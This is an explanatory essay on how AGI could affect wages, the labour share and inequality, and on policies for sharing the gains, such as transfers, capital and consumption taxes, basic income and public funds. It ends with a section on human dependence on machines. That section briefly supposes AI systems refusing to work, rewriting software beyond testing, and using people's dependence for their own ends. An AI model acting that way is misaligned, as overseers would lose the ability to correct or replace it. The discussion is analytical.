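Trammell sorts the possible outcomes by how well machines replace people and by returns to scale, meaning what happens to output if the number of people and machines doubles. With constant returns, output doubles. With decreasing returns, it less than doubles, for example because everyone has to share the same land. With increasing returns, it more than doubles, because a larger economy allows more specialisation. The table shows what happens to the wage if machines become very plentiful and nothing else improves human work.

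| | Machines replace people imperfectly | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Uncertain | Falls |
| Constant returns | Rises | Uncertain |
| Increasing returns | Rises | Rises |

The labour share falls in all six cases, but the wage is certain to fall in only one. Replacement counts as imperfect here even if machines can produce everything without people, as long as a person working with them adds something extra.

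Even with constant returns and imperfect replacement, wages can fall if capital leaves the jobs where it helps people, so a worker can lose out to a machine that does a completely different job. Suppose investors can buy lorries, which need drivers, or data centres, which need nobody. If data centres become twice as productive, investors move money out of lorries until the remaining lorries earn the same return as data centres. In Trammell's formula, if drivers and lorry owners each receive half of the income from haulage, the capital per driver falls by three quarters and drivers' pay falls by half.

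Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, calculates the two thresholds in a model calibrated to the United States. Better AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only if the elasticity exceeds about 3.03. He considers a value that high implausible because it is well above standard estimates. But those estimates are based on machines that could do only some human tasks, and AGI would probably raise the elasticity far above them.

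In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that a lower labour share would raise wages today. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that produces the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is higher, automating more work increases output enough to raise wages.

They test this with American data from 1954 to 2019 and data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 onwards. They find that the labour share is too high in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share, say from 60 to 59.4 per cent of income, would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth over the period to the falling share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

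The estimate describes small changes from the present position, so it cannot simply be extended to AGI. A labour share of zero means a wage of zero, unless output per worker is infinite. For any given amount of capital, there must be a point where further falls in the labour share hurt workers, and no country has come close enough to that point for anyone to know where it is. The result also assumes that firms compete. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that if the labour share falls because firms gain the power to raise prices, wages fall too.

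A more technical doubt is that the study's formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit used to measure capital. For $200 of capital per hour, the logarithm is 5.3 in dollars but −1.6 in thousands of dollars, which reverses the sign of the formula's main term. Refitting the model in the new unit might offset part of the change, but the method doesn't appear to guarantee this. The study is good evidence that a falling labour share doesn't prove wages are falling, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gain.

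An average wage can also hide a loss of jobs. Edhan and Hellman find that, close to full automation, total pay can shrink while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 jobs at £100 a day become 30 jobs at £120, the average wage rises by a fifth, but total pay falls from £10,000 to £3,600 a day.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

A common reply to fears about AGI is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work for which they give up less than a machine would. *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that a highly skilled person may be better at assembly-line work than the people who do it, but she cannot teach at a university while she is on the line. AGI would face the same constraint, so there should still be some work for people.

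The argument from comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't establish how much people's work will pay. Suppose that a robot can use one kilowatt-hour of electricity to write 100 reports or serve 10 meals, and that a person can write 5 reports or serve 5 meals in a day. Serving a meal means giving up 10 reports for the robot but only one for the person, so she has a comparative advantage in serving meals. If robots do both kinds of work, a meal served is worth 10 reports, and she earns ten times as much by serving meals as by writing.

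The five meals she serves in a day are still worth only half a kilowatt-hour, because a robot could serve them for that. If the land and energy that go into a day's food could otherwise supply robots with 3 kilowatt-hours, the food costs six times her daily wage. She cannot afford to eat, even though she has a job, has specialised in the right thing and gains from trade.

Robots need not specialise in reports and leave all the serving to people, which would let the price of a meal rise. Restrepo explains this using David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a partner that is large enough produces both goods and so sets their relative price. A reader who commented on *AGI will not make labor worthless* also doubts that the constraint on machines would last. Nobody can manufacture more university teachers, the reader argues, but the world makes about 90 million cars a year and might one day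 make as many humanoid robots.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* disputes the idea that people will become obsolete like horses, pointing out that new tasks for humans have emerged in the past. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the comparison better, noting that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage does not ensure that there are enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs pay more than some minimum.

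### Demand for human-made services

Customers might keep paying for people to do the kinds of work Korinek lists, such as sport and religious roles. Restrepo doubts that this would preserve much human work that machines could do, because enough computing power can make up for what a machine lacks. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

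It is hard to answer yes to Restrepo's question, but medicine is a favourable example for him because patients mainly want to get well. In a football match or a religious confession, part of what people want is a human player or priest, and no amount of computing power can make a machine human. Such work contradicts his assumption that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power.

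Even a small preference of this kind could support high wages if spending on it kept pace with income. Suppose people always spend 5 per cent of their income on services that must come from a person, and the economy grows to 20 times its present size. Total pay would then equal today's GDP, compared with about 60 per cent of it now. With the same number of workers, average pay would be two thirds higher than today, even though the labour share had fallen to 5 per cent. If people spent only 1 per cent of their income on these services, average pay would be a third of today's.

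Nobody knows what that percentage would be. It might shrink as robots became hard to tell from people, as Korinek and Suh expect even for priests. The pay could also be very unequal, since millions of people can watch the same footballer.

A government could reserve some work for humans by law. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start holding automation back after 14 years, which would keep wages growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced. By then it could pay every worker far more than the protected wage by automating fully and taxing the proceeds, so the policy makes more sense as a temporary measure.

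### Scarce land and energy

The strongest case for very low wages depends on resources that investment cannot produce, such as land. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* compares AGI to population growth before the Industrial Revolution. When more people worked the same land, each added less to output, and wages fell to what a worker needed to survive. AGI would add workers much faster, and since a machine may need less energy than a person, wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

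How quickly wages fall depends on how much production relies on land and other fixed resources. Suppose these resources receive a constant 10 per cent of all income, and the number of workers, human and artificial, grows tenfold together with their equipment. Output then rises about 7.9 times, so the wage falls by 21 per cent. A millionfold expansion would cut the wage to a quarter of its original level. These falls are slow enough for better technology to offset. If the artificial workforce grew tenfold every decade, productivity growth of 2.3 per cent a year would keep wages constant. But if land and energy are hard to replace, their share of income would rise as they became scarcer, and wages would fall faster.

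Epoch AI accepts that improving technology may keep wages up for many years, but argues that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, Epoch AI argues, scarcity will push wages down. The essay's author guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits does little to support the 20-year guess, because Epoch AI also says that we are still far from those limits. For wages to fall that far within 20 years, machines would have to multiply faster than the roads, railways and factories they work with.

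Korinek and Suh find a worse outcome for workers, because in their model scarcity also discourages investment. As capital accumulates, each new machine has less of the fixed resource to work with, until nobody wants to build more, while automation continues. They assume that the fixed resource receives 10 per cent of income and that machines take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, a pace at which wages would otherwise rise forever. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines do.

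That version again holds technology fixed. In a separate version, AI also automates research, and technology improves so quickly that wages recover from their collapse and grow without limit. Korinek and Suh consider both forces plausible but do not combine them, so their paper cannot show which would be stronger. Trammell thinks scarcity is currently a weak force because natural resources account for only a small share of total income. Restrepo adds that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

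Scarcity that lowers wages also raises rents. Restrepo shows that if AGI lowered wages in this way, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still be higher than before, even excluding income from computers. A family that owned some land could therefore gain more in rent than it lost in pay, while a family that relied only on wages would be poorer.

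## Who receives the gains and how they could be shared

A family that relies on wages can still share in the gains from AI if total pay rises, or if a government taxes owners of capital and passes the money on. In the extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 1.32 times as large as it would be without AI, and workers receive 45 per cent of it. Their total pay is about the same as it would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.6), so owners of capital receive the entire increase.

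Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP. If GDP without AI were 100, workers would earn 60, of which cognitive workers would earn about 37. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose 31 per cent of their income, or nearly 12, because they earn less and fewer of them have jobs. GDP rises to 132, so their loss is about 9 per cent of it. Owners gain about 33, so they could pay the whole transfer and keep nearly two thirds of their gain. The American government already spends roughly the same share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare, its pension and health programmes for older people.

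A smaller transfer can be harder to afford when the economy grows less. In the variant where GDP rises by only 7.2 per cent and total pay falls, compensating cognitive workers would cost less than 6 per cent of GDP but would take 84 per cent of the gain in GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario.

### Why growth makes compensation cheaper

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a blog post by the economist Alex Tabarrok, applies the same arithmetic to a period of ten years. Without AI, income per person grows by 2 per cent a year and workers receive 60 per cent of it. The transfer that keeps their total income on that path is

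transfer as a share of GDP = 0.60 / G − labour share,

where G is GDP with AI divided by GDP without it. If AI raises growth to 5 per cent a year, G is 1.34 after ten years, and the labour share can fall to 45 per cent before workers need any transfer. With growth of 10 per cent, G is 2.13 and the share can fall to 28 per cent.

Tabarrok compares three views of AI. The table's last column adds the more ambitious aim of letting workers keep 60 per cent of GDP.

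| View of AI | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer that keeps workers' income on its no-AI path | Transfer that keeps workers' share at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces few workers and adds little output (after Acemoglu) | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| It also creates new human tasks (Tabarrok's own view) | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | 8.6% of GDP |
| It displaces three quarters of labour income (after Amodei) | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |

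The bottom row surprises Tabarrok most, because a transfer of 5.3 per cent is still enough to compensate workers when they earn less than a quarter of GDP. But it is enough only because the aim is only to leave workers with exactly what they would have had without AI. GDP has more than doubled, and owners' income has almost quadrupled even after they pay for the transfer.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, also find that the tax rate depends on the government's aim. In their model, a government taxes the well-paid engineers who build AI and gives the money to the workers AI replaces. If it only wants to keep the replaced workers at their old level of consumption, the rate first rises and then falls as AI improves, because a richer economy can raise a fixed sum with a lower rate. If it wants all workers to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

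Korinek and colleagues doubt that compensation would happen automatically, and note that the American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports were mostly left to cope alone. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) write that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they say only that progress can make everybody better off, without explaining how.

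In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) calls this too pessimistic for three reasons. First, the workforce can shift between occupations without anyone retraining, as when an accountant retires and a young person becomes a nurse instead of an accountant. Second, governments have paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners about 5 per cent of GDP after abolition. Third, a government can help workers by taxing consumption instead of pay. If workers do 45 per cent of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from pay to consumption saves them 55 cents. American payroll taxes raise about 6 per cent of GDP, so a large amount of tax could be moved.

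These replies are weaker for the people who lose most. Tabarrok admits that retirement and entry do little by 2030. The American benefits were less than 3 per cent of GDP, and Britain paid its settlement only once, whereas displaced workers would need support every year. Lower payroll taxes help people with jobs, including the electricians whose wages have risen, while an unemployed accountant would pay more for her groceries. The saving of 55 cents also shrinks if owners reinvest most of their income, because workers then do more than 45 per cent of the spending.

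Tabarrok also extended the model behind the three scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a whole would need a transfer only in the modest scenario. But the model has no robots, so the longer run assumes that machines don't replace electricians at any point in those ten years.

### What the totals hide

Some workers can become much worse off even if workers' total income does not fall. Jackson and Kanik divide workers by how AI affects them. In their model, pay rises faster than GDP for engineers and researchers who build AI, and in line with GDP for people such as nurses and managers, who use AI but cannot be replaced by it. Translators, clerks and routine programmers compete directly with AI, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Most of them stay employed by moving to work that AI does not do, but those jobs pay less.

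Ownership is also far from equal. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent hold no shares. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. An average household in the top group would therefore receive about 2,700 times as much in dividends from these shares as an average household in the bottom half.

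About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. An ordinary house does not help anyone make chips or robots, and much of its value comes from being near jobs. Land for solar panels and factories might eventually become expensive, but the price of a typical American house would currently buy 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

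Differences between countries may be harder to reduce. For about 75 years, poor countries have grown faster on average than rich ones because they could import machines and methods that made their cheap labour more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this advantage disappears when machines no longer need labour. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as a rich one would then continue to have roughly a tenth as much income per person. Natural resources would help some countries, as oil already attracts data centres to the Gulf. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income worldwide, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

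In his talk to the Bank of England, Korinek called the challenge "most severe for global income distribution". A rich country's government can tax the AI companies on its territory and compensate its clerks. The government of a country that has lost its software exports to those companies has nobody comparable to tax. Its people still gain from cheap AI medical advice or tutoring, but they need an income to pay for what AI does not make cheap.

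The transfers also need a source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), like the players in RAND's games, worry that revenue from taxes on pay may shrink just when governments need it most. If a government takes 30 per cent of pay and 15 per cent of capital income, it collects 24 per cent of GDP without AI, but would collect only about 18 per cent in the bottom row of Tabarrok's table. Since GDP more than doubles in that row, the government would still have over 60 per cent more money than without AI and could afford its existing programmes. It would struggle if public salaries, hospitals and benefits had to keep up with the rest of the economy.

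### Normal returns and rents

Whether taxing owners slows the economy depends on why they earn so much. Investors fund a data centre only if they expect to recover its cost and earn enough to make the wait and risk worthwhile. Economists call this a normal return. Anything above it is a rent, and losing it would give the owner no reason to close the data centre. Rents can come from market power, which lets a company with few rivals charge high prices.

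Suppose a data centre costs £100 million to build and investors need £8 million a year from it after allowing for wear. A company with many competitors would earn about £8 million, while a company with none might earn £20 million, of which £12 million is rent, meaning income above what investors need. A 25 per cent tax on all capital income would leave the company without competitors with £15 million, so it would still build. The company with competitors would keep only £6 million, so its investors would put their money elsewhere. A tax only on income above £8 million would not stop either company from building.

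Market power also makes the total gain smaller. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a monopolist charges more for AI, so firms use less of it. AI then displaces fewer workers, but the economy produces less. Early on, the monopolist's profit grows more slowly than displaced workers' losses, so a tax on that profit cannot compensate them, and the government also has to tax the engineers who make the AI. Later, a tax on the profit is enough. The model has no data centres or other capital, so it is of little use for deciding how to tax normal returns on capital.

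Tax authorities would find it hard to measure rents. A company that spent billions on failed AI models before one succeeded may look very profitable, though part of that profit only compensates for the earlier risk. If governments took all of it, investors would be less willing to fund the next attempt. According to the summary *AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI can bring innovators more than their innovations cost. Only the excess that remains after counting the cost of failed attempts can be taxed without discouraging investment.

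Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it in response. But if land and other natural resources earn about 5 per cent of income, even taxing away all of those earnings would pay for little more than half of the 9 per cent transfer.

### Whether inequality would keep growing

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but may be right about a fully automated future. When machines needed workers, each additional machine was worth less than the one before and raised wages, so saving by the rich also helped everyone else. If machines need no workers, owners can add more of them without lowering their returns much.

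The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that the figure for income might settle at about 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

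Small differences in saving or returns would push inequality higher still. If two families start with equal wealth, and one fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years and more than six times as large after a century. Rich families can already buy investments that others cannot, such as shares in AI start-ups. The proportion of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

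Trammell and Patel therefore favour a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth and are especially high on large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. They want countries to coordinate because investors could otherwise shift their money to places with lower taxes. If machines earned 5 per cent a year, an investor with capital in two countries who put all new money into the one with lower taxes would need around a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At 100 per cent, it would take a year.

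Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that a labour share of zero is a "knife-edge". Unless machines replace people perfectly, labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps growing forever. For that to happen, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and persuade people to save. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. If it loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, an additional machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines there already are. Otherwise the capital share stops rising, perhaps at 70 or 80 per cent.

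This is a good objection to predicting a share of exactly zero, especially for AI that falls short of AGI. But if owners received 80 per cent of all income and ownership stayed as unequal as it is today, incomes would be far more unequal than in any country now.

Economic Forces is more convincing when it argues that the tax itself could hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a fixed return after tax, and owners of capital always receive 40 per cent of income. A 25 per cent tax on capital income then leads people to build fewer machines until the return before tax rises by a third. The table shows the results, with output before the tax set at 100.

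| | Before the tax | Just after | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Pay | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Pay plus revenue | 60 | 70 | 58 |

A tax on machines helps workers at first, because the machines already exist. In the long run it leaves workers slightly worse off, even if the government gives them all the revenue. An agreement between countries would not prevent this, since people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it.

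The calculation assumes that workers still earn most of the income. If pay were close to zero, people without capital would have little to lose from lower wages, and revenue from a capital tax could provide most of their income. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel concede that it would slow growth more than it would today, because growth in the future they describe comes from building more machines. They think equality would be worth the slower growth. A capital tax is therefore easier to defend after full automation than during the transition, although a government that waited would face much richer opponents.

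One alternative is to tax consumption, as the economist Basil Halperin has pointed out in the same debate. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, does not discourage saving. In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel accept that this would be efficient in a simple model of full automation. The tax can also limit inequality in spending, but they object that ownership would still become more and more concentrated.

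### Ways of sharing the gains

A government has to decide how to raise money and who gets it before it knows how fast AI will advance. The table compares the main options, including two taxes that could fund any of the others.

| Policy | Who pays | Who receives | Weakness if AI advances slowly | Weakness if AI advances quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers or employers | People who lose a job and take one with lower pay | Few people need it | It pays nothing to people who find no job |
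| Basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone | Most of the money goes to people AI has not harmed | Taxes on pay cannot fund it |
| Public fund or shares | Taxpayers, or companies that hand over shares | Everyone | Returns are ordinary, and other programmes have less money | The fund is still too small |
| Consumption tax | Everyone who buys things | Whoever the government chooses | Workers pay most of it | Owners who reinvest pay little |
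| Capital tax | Owners, and workers if investment falls | Whoever the government chooses | Lower investment reduces pay | Owners move new investment abroad |
| Shares of computing power | Taxpayers or owners of data centres | Everyone | The shares are worth little | Old chips lose their value |

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between an old salary and a new, lower one. If an accountant who earned $90,000 takes a job at $60,000, a scheme that covers half the gap for two years pays her $15,000 a year. This encourages people to accept a new job quickly, which suits the modest and substantial scenarios. It does little for the 18 per cent of cognitive workers who are unemployed in the extreme scenario.

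A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. It reaches every displaced worker, but also people who have lost nothing. In the extreme scenario, replacing what cognitive workers lose on average would cost about 9 per cent of GDP if only they were paid, but about 14 per cent if all workers received the same payment, because cognitive workers make up about 62 per cent of the workforce.

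A common objection to guaranteed income is that people would stop working. The largest recent American trial, in Texas and Illinois, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), who ran the trial, report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and weekly work by about 1.3 hours. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's, a fairly small loss compared with the $12,000 a year they received. The trial did not find that recipients used the extra time to get better jobs.

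In an economy that still needs workers, the lost hours reduce output. AGI would make that loss much smaller, because machines could do the work instead. But people in the trial knew the payments would end after three years, and the money came from outside donors. The trial therefore could not show how people would behave if the payments were permanent, or what would happen if their own country had to fund them through taxes.

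A public fund would own shares for all citizens and pay them the returns. If it earned 6.5 per cent a year, the return on capital in the model without AI, it would have to be worth about 1.4 times GDP to pay out 9 per cent of GDP every year. It would take about 30 years to reach that size if the government put in 2 per cent of GDP annually and reinvested all the returns while the economy grew at 2 per cent. A fund is therefore of little use in an emergency unless companies hand over shares directly. Buying shares after investors have recognised the value of AI would also be expensive.

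The main problem for a consumption tax is that it misses income that owners reinvest. In the bottom row of Tabarrok's table, owners receive 77 per cent of GDP. If they spent only a tenth of it, a 20 per cent tax on their spending would raise about 1.5 per cent of GDP, much less than the 5.3 per cent that workers need. Korinek and Lockwood still see a role for consumption taxes in the first stage, when AI displaces workers. But TaxProf Blog's *Korinek and Lockwood on Public Finance in the Age of AI* quotes their warning that human consumption may shrink as a tax base.

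Sam Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power behind a powerful AI, which they could use, sell or give away. This could protect people against falling wages, because in Restrepo's model a unit of computing power becomes more valuable as AI improves. However, Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, which would leave a chip worth about a sixth of its original price after five years. People would need a claim on a percentage of all computing power, including future chips, and somebody would have to pay for those chips.

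Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes changing policies as unemployment rises. At 10 per cent unemployment, slightly below the 11.9 per cent in the extreme scenario, the priority is better unemployment insurance, with extra help for the industries affected. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, Anthropic would consider basic income, public wealth funds and sharing company equity, though it says it is less certain about the right answers there. Matching the response to the level of unemployment avoids paying for a crisis that never comes. But a fund that takes 30 years to build would have to be started before unemployment reaches 10 per cent.

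### The DeepMind Institute's assessment

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's AI company launched the institute in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI. One of these essays, *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), evaluates eleven economic policies. Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, whose parent company would pay some of the taxes under discussion and owns many of the data centres. This is a reason to check how they treat policies that would cost Google money, though it does not make their judgements wrong.

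Jacobs and Imas assess the policies on four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. It is useful to assess welfare (how well people live) separately from agency (how much say they have over their own lives and their society) because a policy can improve one without the other. A generous monthly payment may free people from worrying about food and rent, yet leave them with no say over the companies that fund it or the government that could stop it.

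Nobody knows which scenario will occur, so it matters whether a policy would work in more than one. Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, with targeted support for industries. A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. If the guarantee is £10,000 and the payment falls by 40p for each pound earned, a person with no earnings receives £10,000, a person earning £15,000 receives £4,000, and the payment ends at £25,000.

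Spending rises automatically when people lose their pay and falls when they find work, so the government does not have to predict how fast AI will advance. But it must find the money just as its revenue from taxes on pay is falling. The paper's ratings come from an automated method using several software agents, so they are better for comparing many policies quickly than for predicting how voters and companies would respond.

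A negative income tax mainly improves welfare. To have agency, people might also need to own assets. Epoch AI describes the argument that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support citizens whose work has lost its value, whereas "universal basic capital" would give each citizen productive assets. Those who hold power might not agree to either. Owning shares brings little agency if the shares carry no votes, and people who are free to sell their shares can lose both the income and the votes. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people may spend their capital, because in a fully automated economy someone who spent it all could not earn it back.

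## What it means to depend on machines

A person who lives on a basic income or on shares in AI companies needs machines to keep producing and someone to keep paying her. She depends on both if she can neither replace them nor give them up without severe loss, and if others set the terms. To judge how far anyone depends on something, one can ask how much they would lose without it, whether a substitute exists, and who can withhold it.

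A substitute only helps if it arrives in time. Suppose a factory has parts for ten days and needs 30 days to find another supplier. If its present supplier stops, it loses 20 days of production. More generally,

loss = loss per day × (days to find a substitute − days of reserves),

and the loss is zero if the reserves outlast the search. The factory can therefore become less dependent without using fewer parts, by storing more of them or by paying a second supplier to stand ready.

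People depend on a machine to the extent that losing it would harm them, however often they use it. A hospital may need its emergency generator for only a few hours a year, yet patients could die if it failed. An accountant who uses a calculator all day depends on it less, because if it breaks she can buy another within the hour.

Dependence is also different from loss of control, which means no longer being able to decide in practice what a thing does. A hospital may decide exactly what its records software does and still depend on the company that can cancel the licence. The owner of a runaway drone has lost control of it but doesn't depend on it. Having both problems is worse than having either alone, because people then can't direct the machine and can't stop it without serious harm to themselves.

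### Four kinds of dependence

People can depend on machines for income, essential services such as water and power, knowledge and skill, and decisions. They depend on a machine for skill if nobody can do or check the work without it. They depend on it for decisions if they can no longer choose well, or fast enough, without following its advice. Lost skills can take longer to replace than lost income, since a government can send out payments within weeks but training a surgeon takes years.

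The table applies the three questions to four cases.

| Case | Cost of stopping | Substitute | Who can withhold the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city and its electricity grid | Water, hospitals and payments fail within hours or days | Generators, for a few users and a short time | The grid company and its fuel suppliers |
| A pensioner and her pension | Most of her income | Savings or relatives, rarely a job | The pension fund or the government, within the law |
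| A citizen of an oil state | Public services, and perhaps her job | Few other industries | The rulers and foreign buyers |
| A firm whose staff cannot read its software | The business stops | New software, after months or years | Apparently nobody, if the firm owns the software |

A pensioner depends heavily on her pension, but few people would call her situation alarming. She has a legal claim to the money, she can vote, and the people who run the fund have little to gain by cheating her. Dependence is therefore not always bad, and much of the danger comes from lacking protections like these.

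The firm is the hardest case for the definition because no outsider can take its software away. But the software needs repairs, and if only an AI system can make them, the firm depends on whoever supplies that system.

Dependence on a machine changes if the machine makes its own decisions. If an AI system ran the grid and chose which districts to cut off in a shortage, the city would depend on the system's decisions as well as on the grid's electricity. People could overrule the system safely only if engineers still knew how to balance the grid themselves. If AI decided pension claims, a pensioner's rights would protect her only if a court could find out why the system had refused her claim and order the pension paid.

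In a country that lives on oil, the people who control the wells have power over citizens' income, which has political effects of its own. If AI systems earned the country's income instead, the rulers would depend on them too, because AI systems, unlike oil, could refuse to work. A firm can test ordinary software that its staff cannot read, because the program behaves the same way from one day to the next. If an AI agent rewrites the program every night, the previous day's tests may miss new faults. Whether an AI system would ever use this dependence for its own ends is a separate question.

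### From Butler to Bill Joy

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would be treated kindly and perhaps be better off, but they would no longer be in charge. For the time being, he thought, people and machines needed each other, because machines relied on people to build, feed and repair them. He proposed destroying every machine, and wrote that if this was impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

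This last step doesn't follow, because people can depend on something without being controlled by it. A country cannot give up farming either, but its crops do not control it. Giving up steam engines in 1863 would have been ruinous, but the engines could not refuse to work or set conditions for working. Butler is more convincing when he argues that the need is mutual. As long as machines need people to build and repair them, people can withhold that work. AGI with capable robots could remove this protection, because machines could then build and repair one another.

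Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied control in machines and living things, defended Butler against people who thought a machine could never do more than its makers had put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to draughts programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He accepted that people can perhaps understand any machine eventually, but they may understand it too late. As machines learn, their designers and operators lose track of many of the steps that lead to a result.

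Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He can switch the factory off, but he lacks the information that would tell him to. Wiener also compared intelligent machines to learned Greek slaves, who must often have governed their less intelligent Roman masters, since complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He did not expect such machines to make life easy, and wrote in a later book that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019).

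The best-known statement of the argument appears in *Why the future doesn't need us* by Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others, including a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

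Kaczynski assumed that machines would do everything better than people. He expected neither that people would deliberately hand over power nor that machines would seize it. Instead, people would drift into having "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions". With one addition, his argument has four steps:

1. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the results are better.
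2. People who no longer do the work lose the skill, or never acquire it.
3. The systems that keep society running become too complex for people to manage.
4. Switching the machines off becomes ruinous, so people have to accept what the machines decide.

The step about skill is an addition to Kaczynski's argument. He thought growing complexity would overwhelm people even if they forgot nothing, but the argument is stronger if they also lose abilities they once had.

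### Sensible choices that add up badly

Organizations can become too dependent on machines as a group even when each one's decision to delegate is sensible. Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI for diagnosis, and each can save money by no longer training doctors to work without it. If only one hospital stops the training and its AI fails, it can borrow doctors from the other 99. But if all 100 have stopped and use the same AI, there are no doctors to borrow when it fails. A hospital that continues the training pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the others, so all of them are likely to train too few doctors to work without AI.

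The step about switching off is weaker than it looks because people seldom need to shut down everything at once. A city unhappy with its grid operator needs to be able to replace the operator without interrupting the electricity supply. Depending on a service is therefore much less dangerous if people can correct or replace the system that provides it.

People may also lose the ability to choose a replacement for an AI system they depend on. If AI runs the power grid better than any person could, its replacement will be another AI system, and someone has to judge which is better. People who cannot judge this would have to ask a third system. That could work if the systems were independent and errors showed up quickly, as a blackout does, but it would work badly where errors take years to appear, as in pension investments or long-term medical treatment.

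Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with robots. The same reply would be a poor answer to Kaczynski's argument about dependence, because Kaczynski expected dependence to arise gradually and without much resistance.

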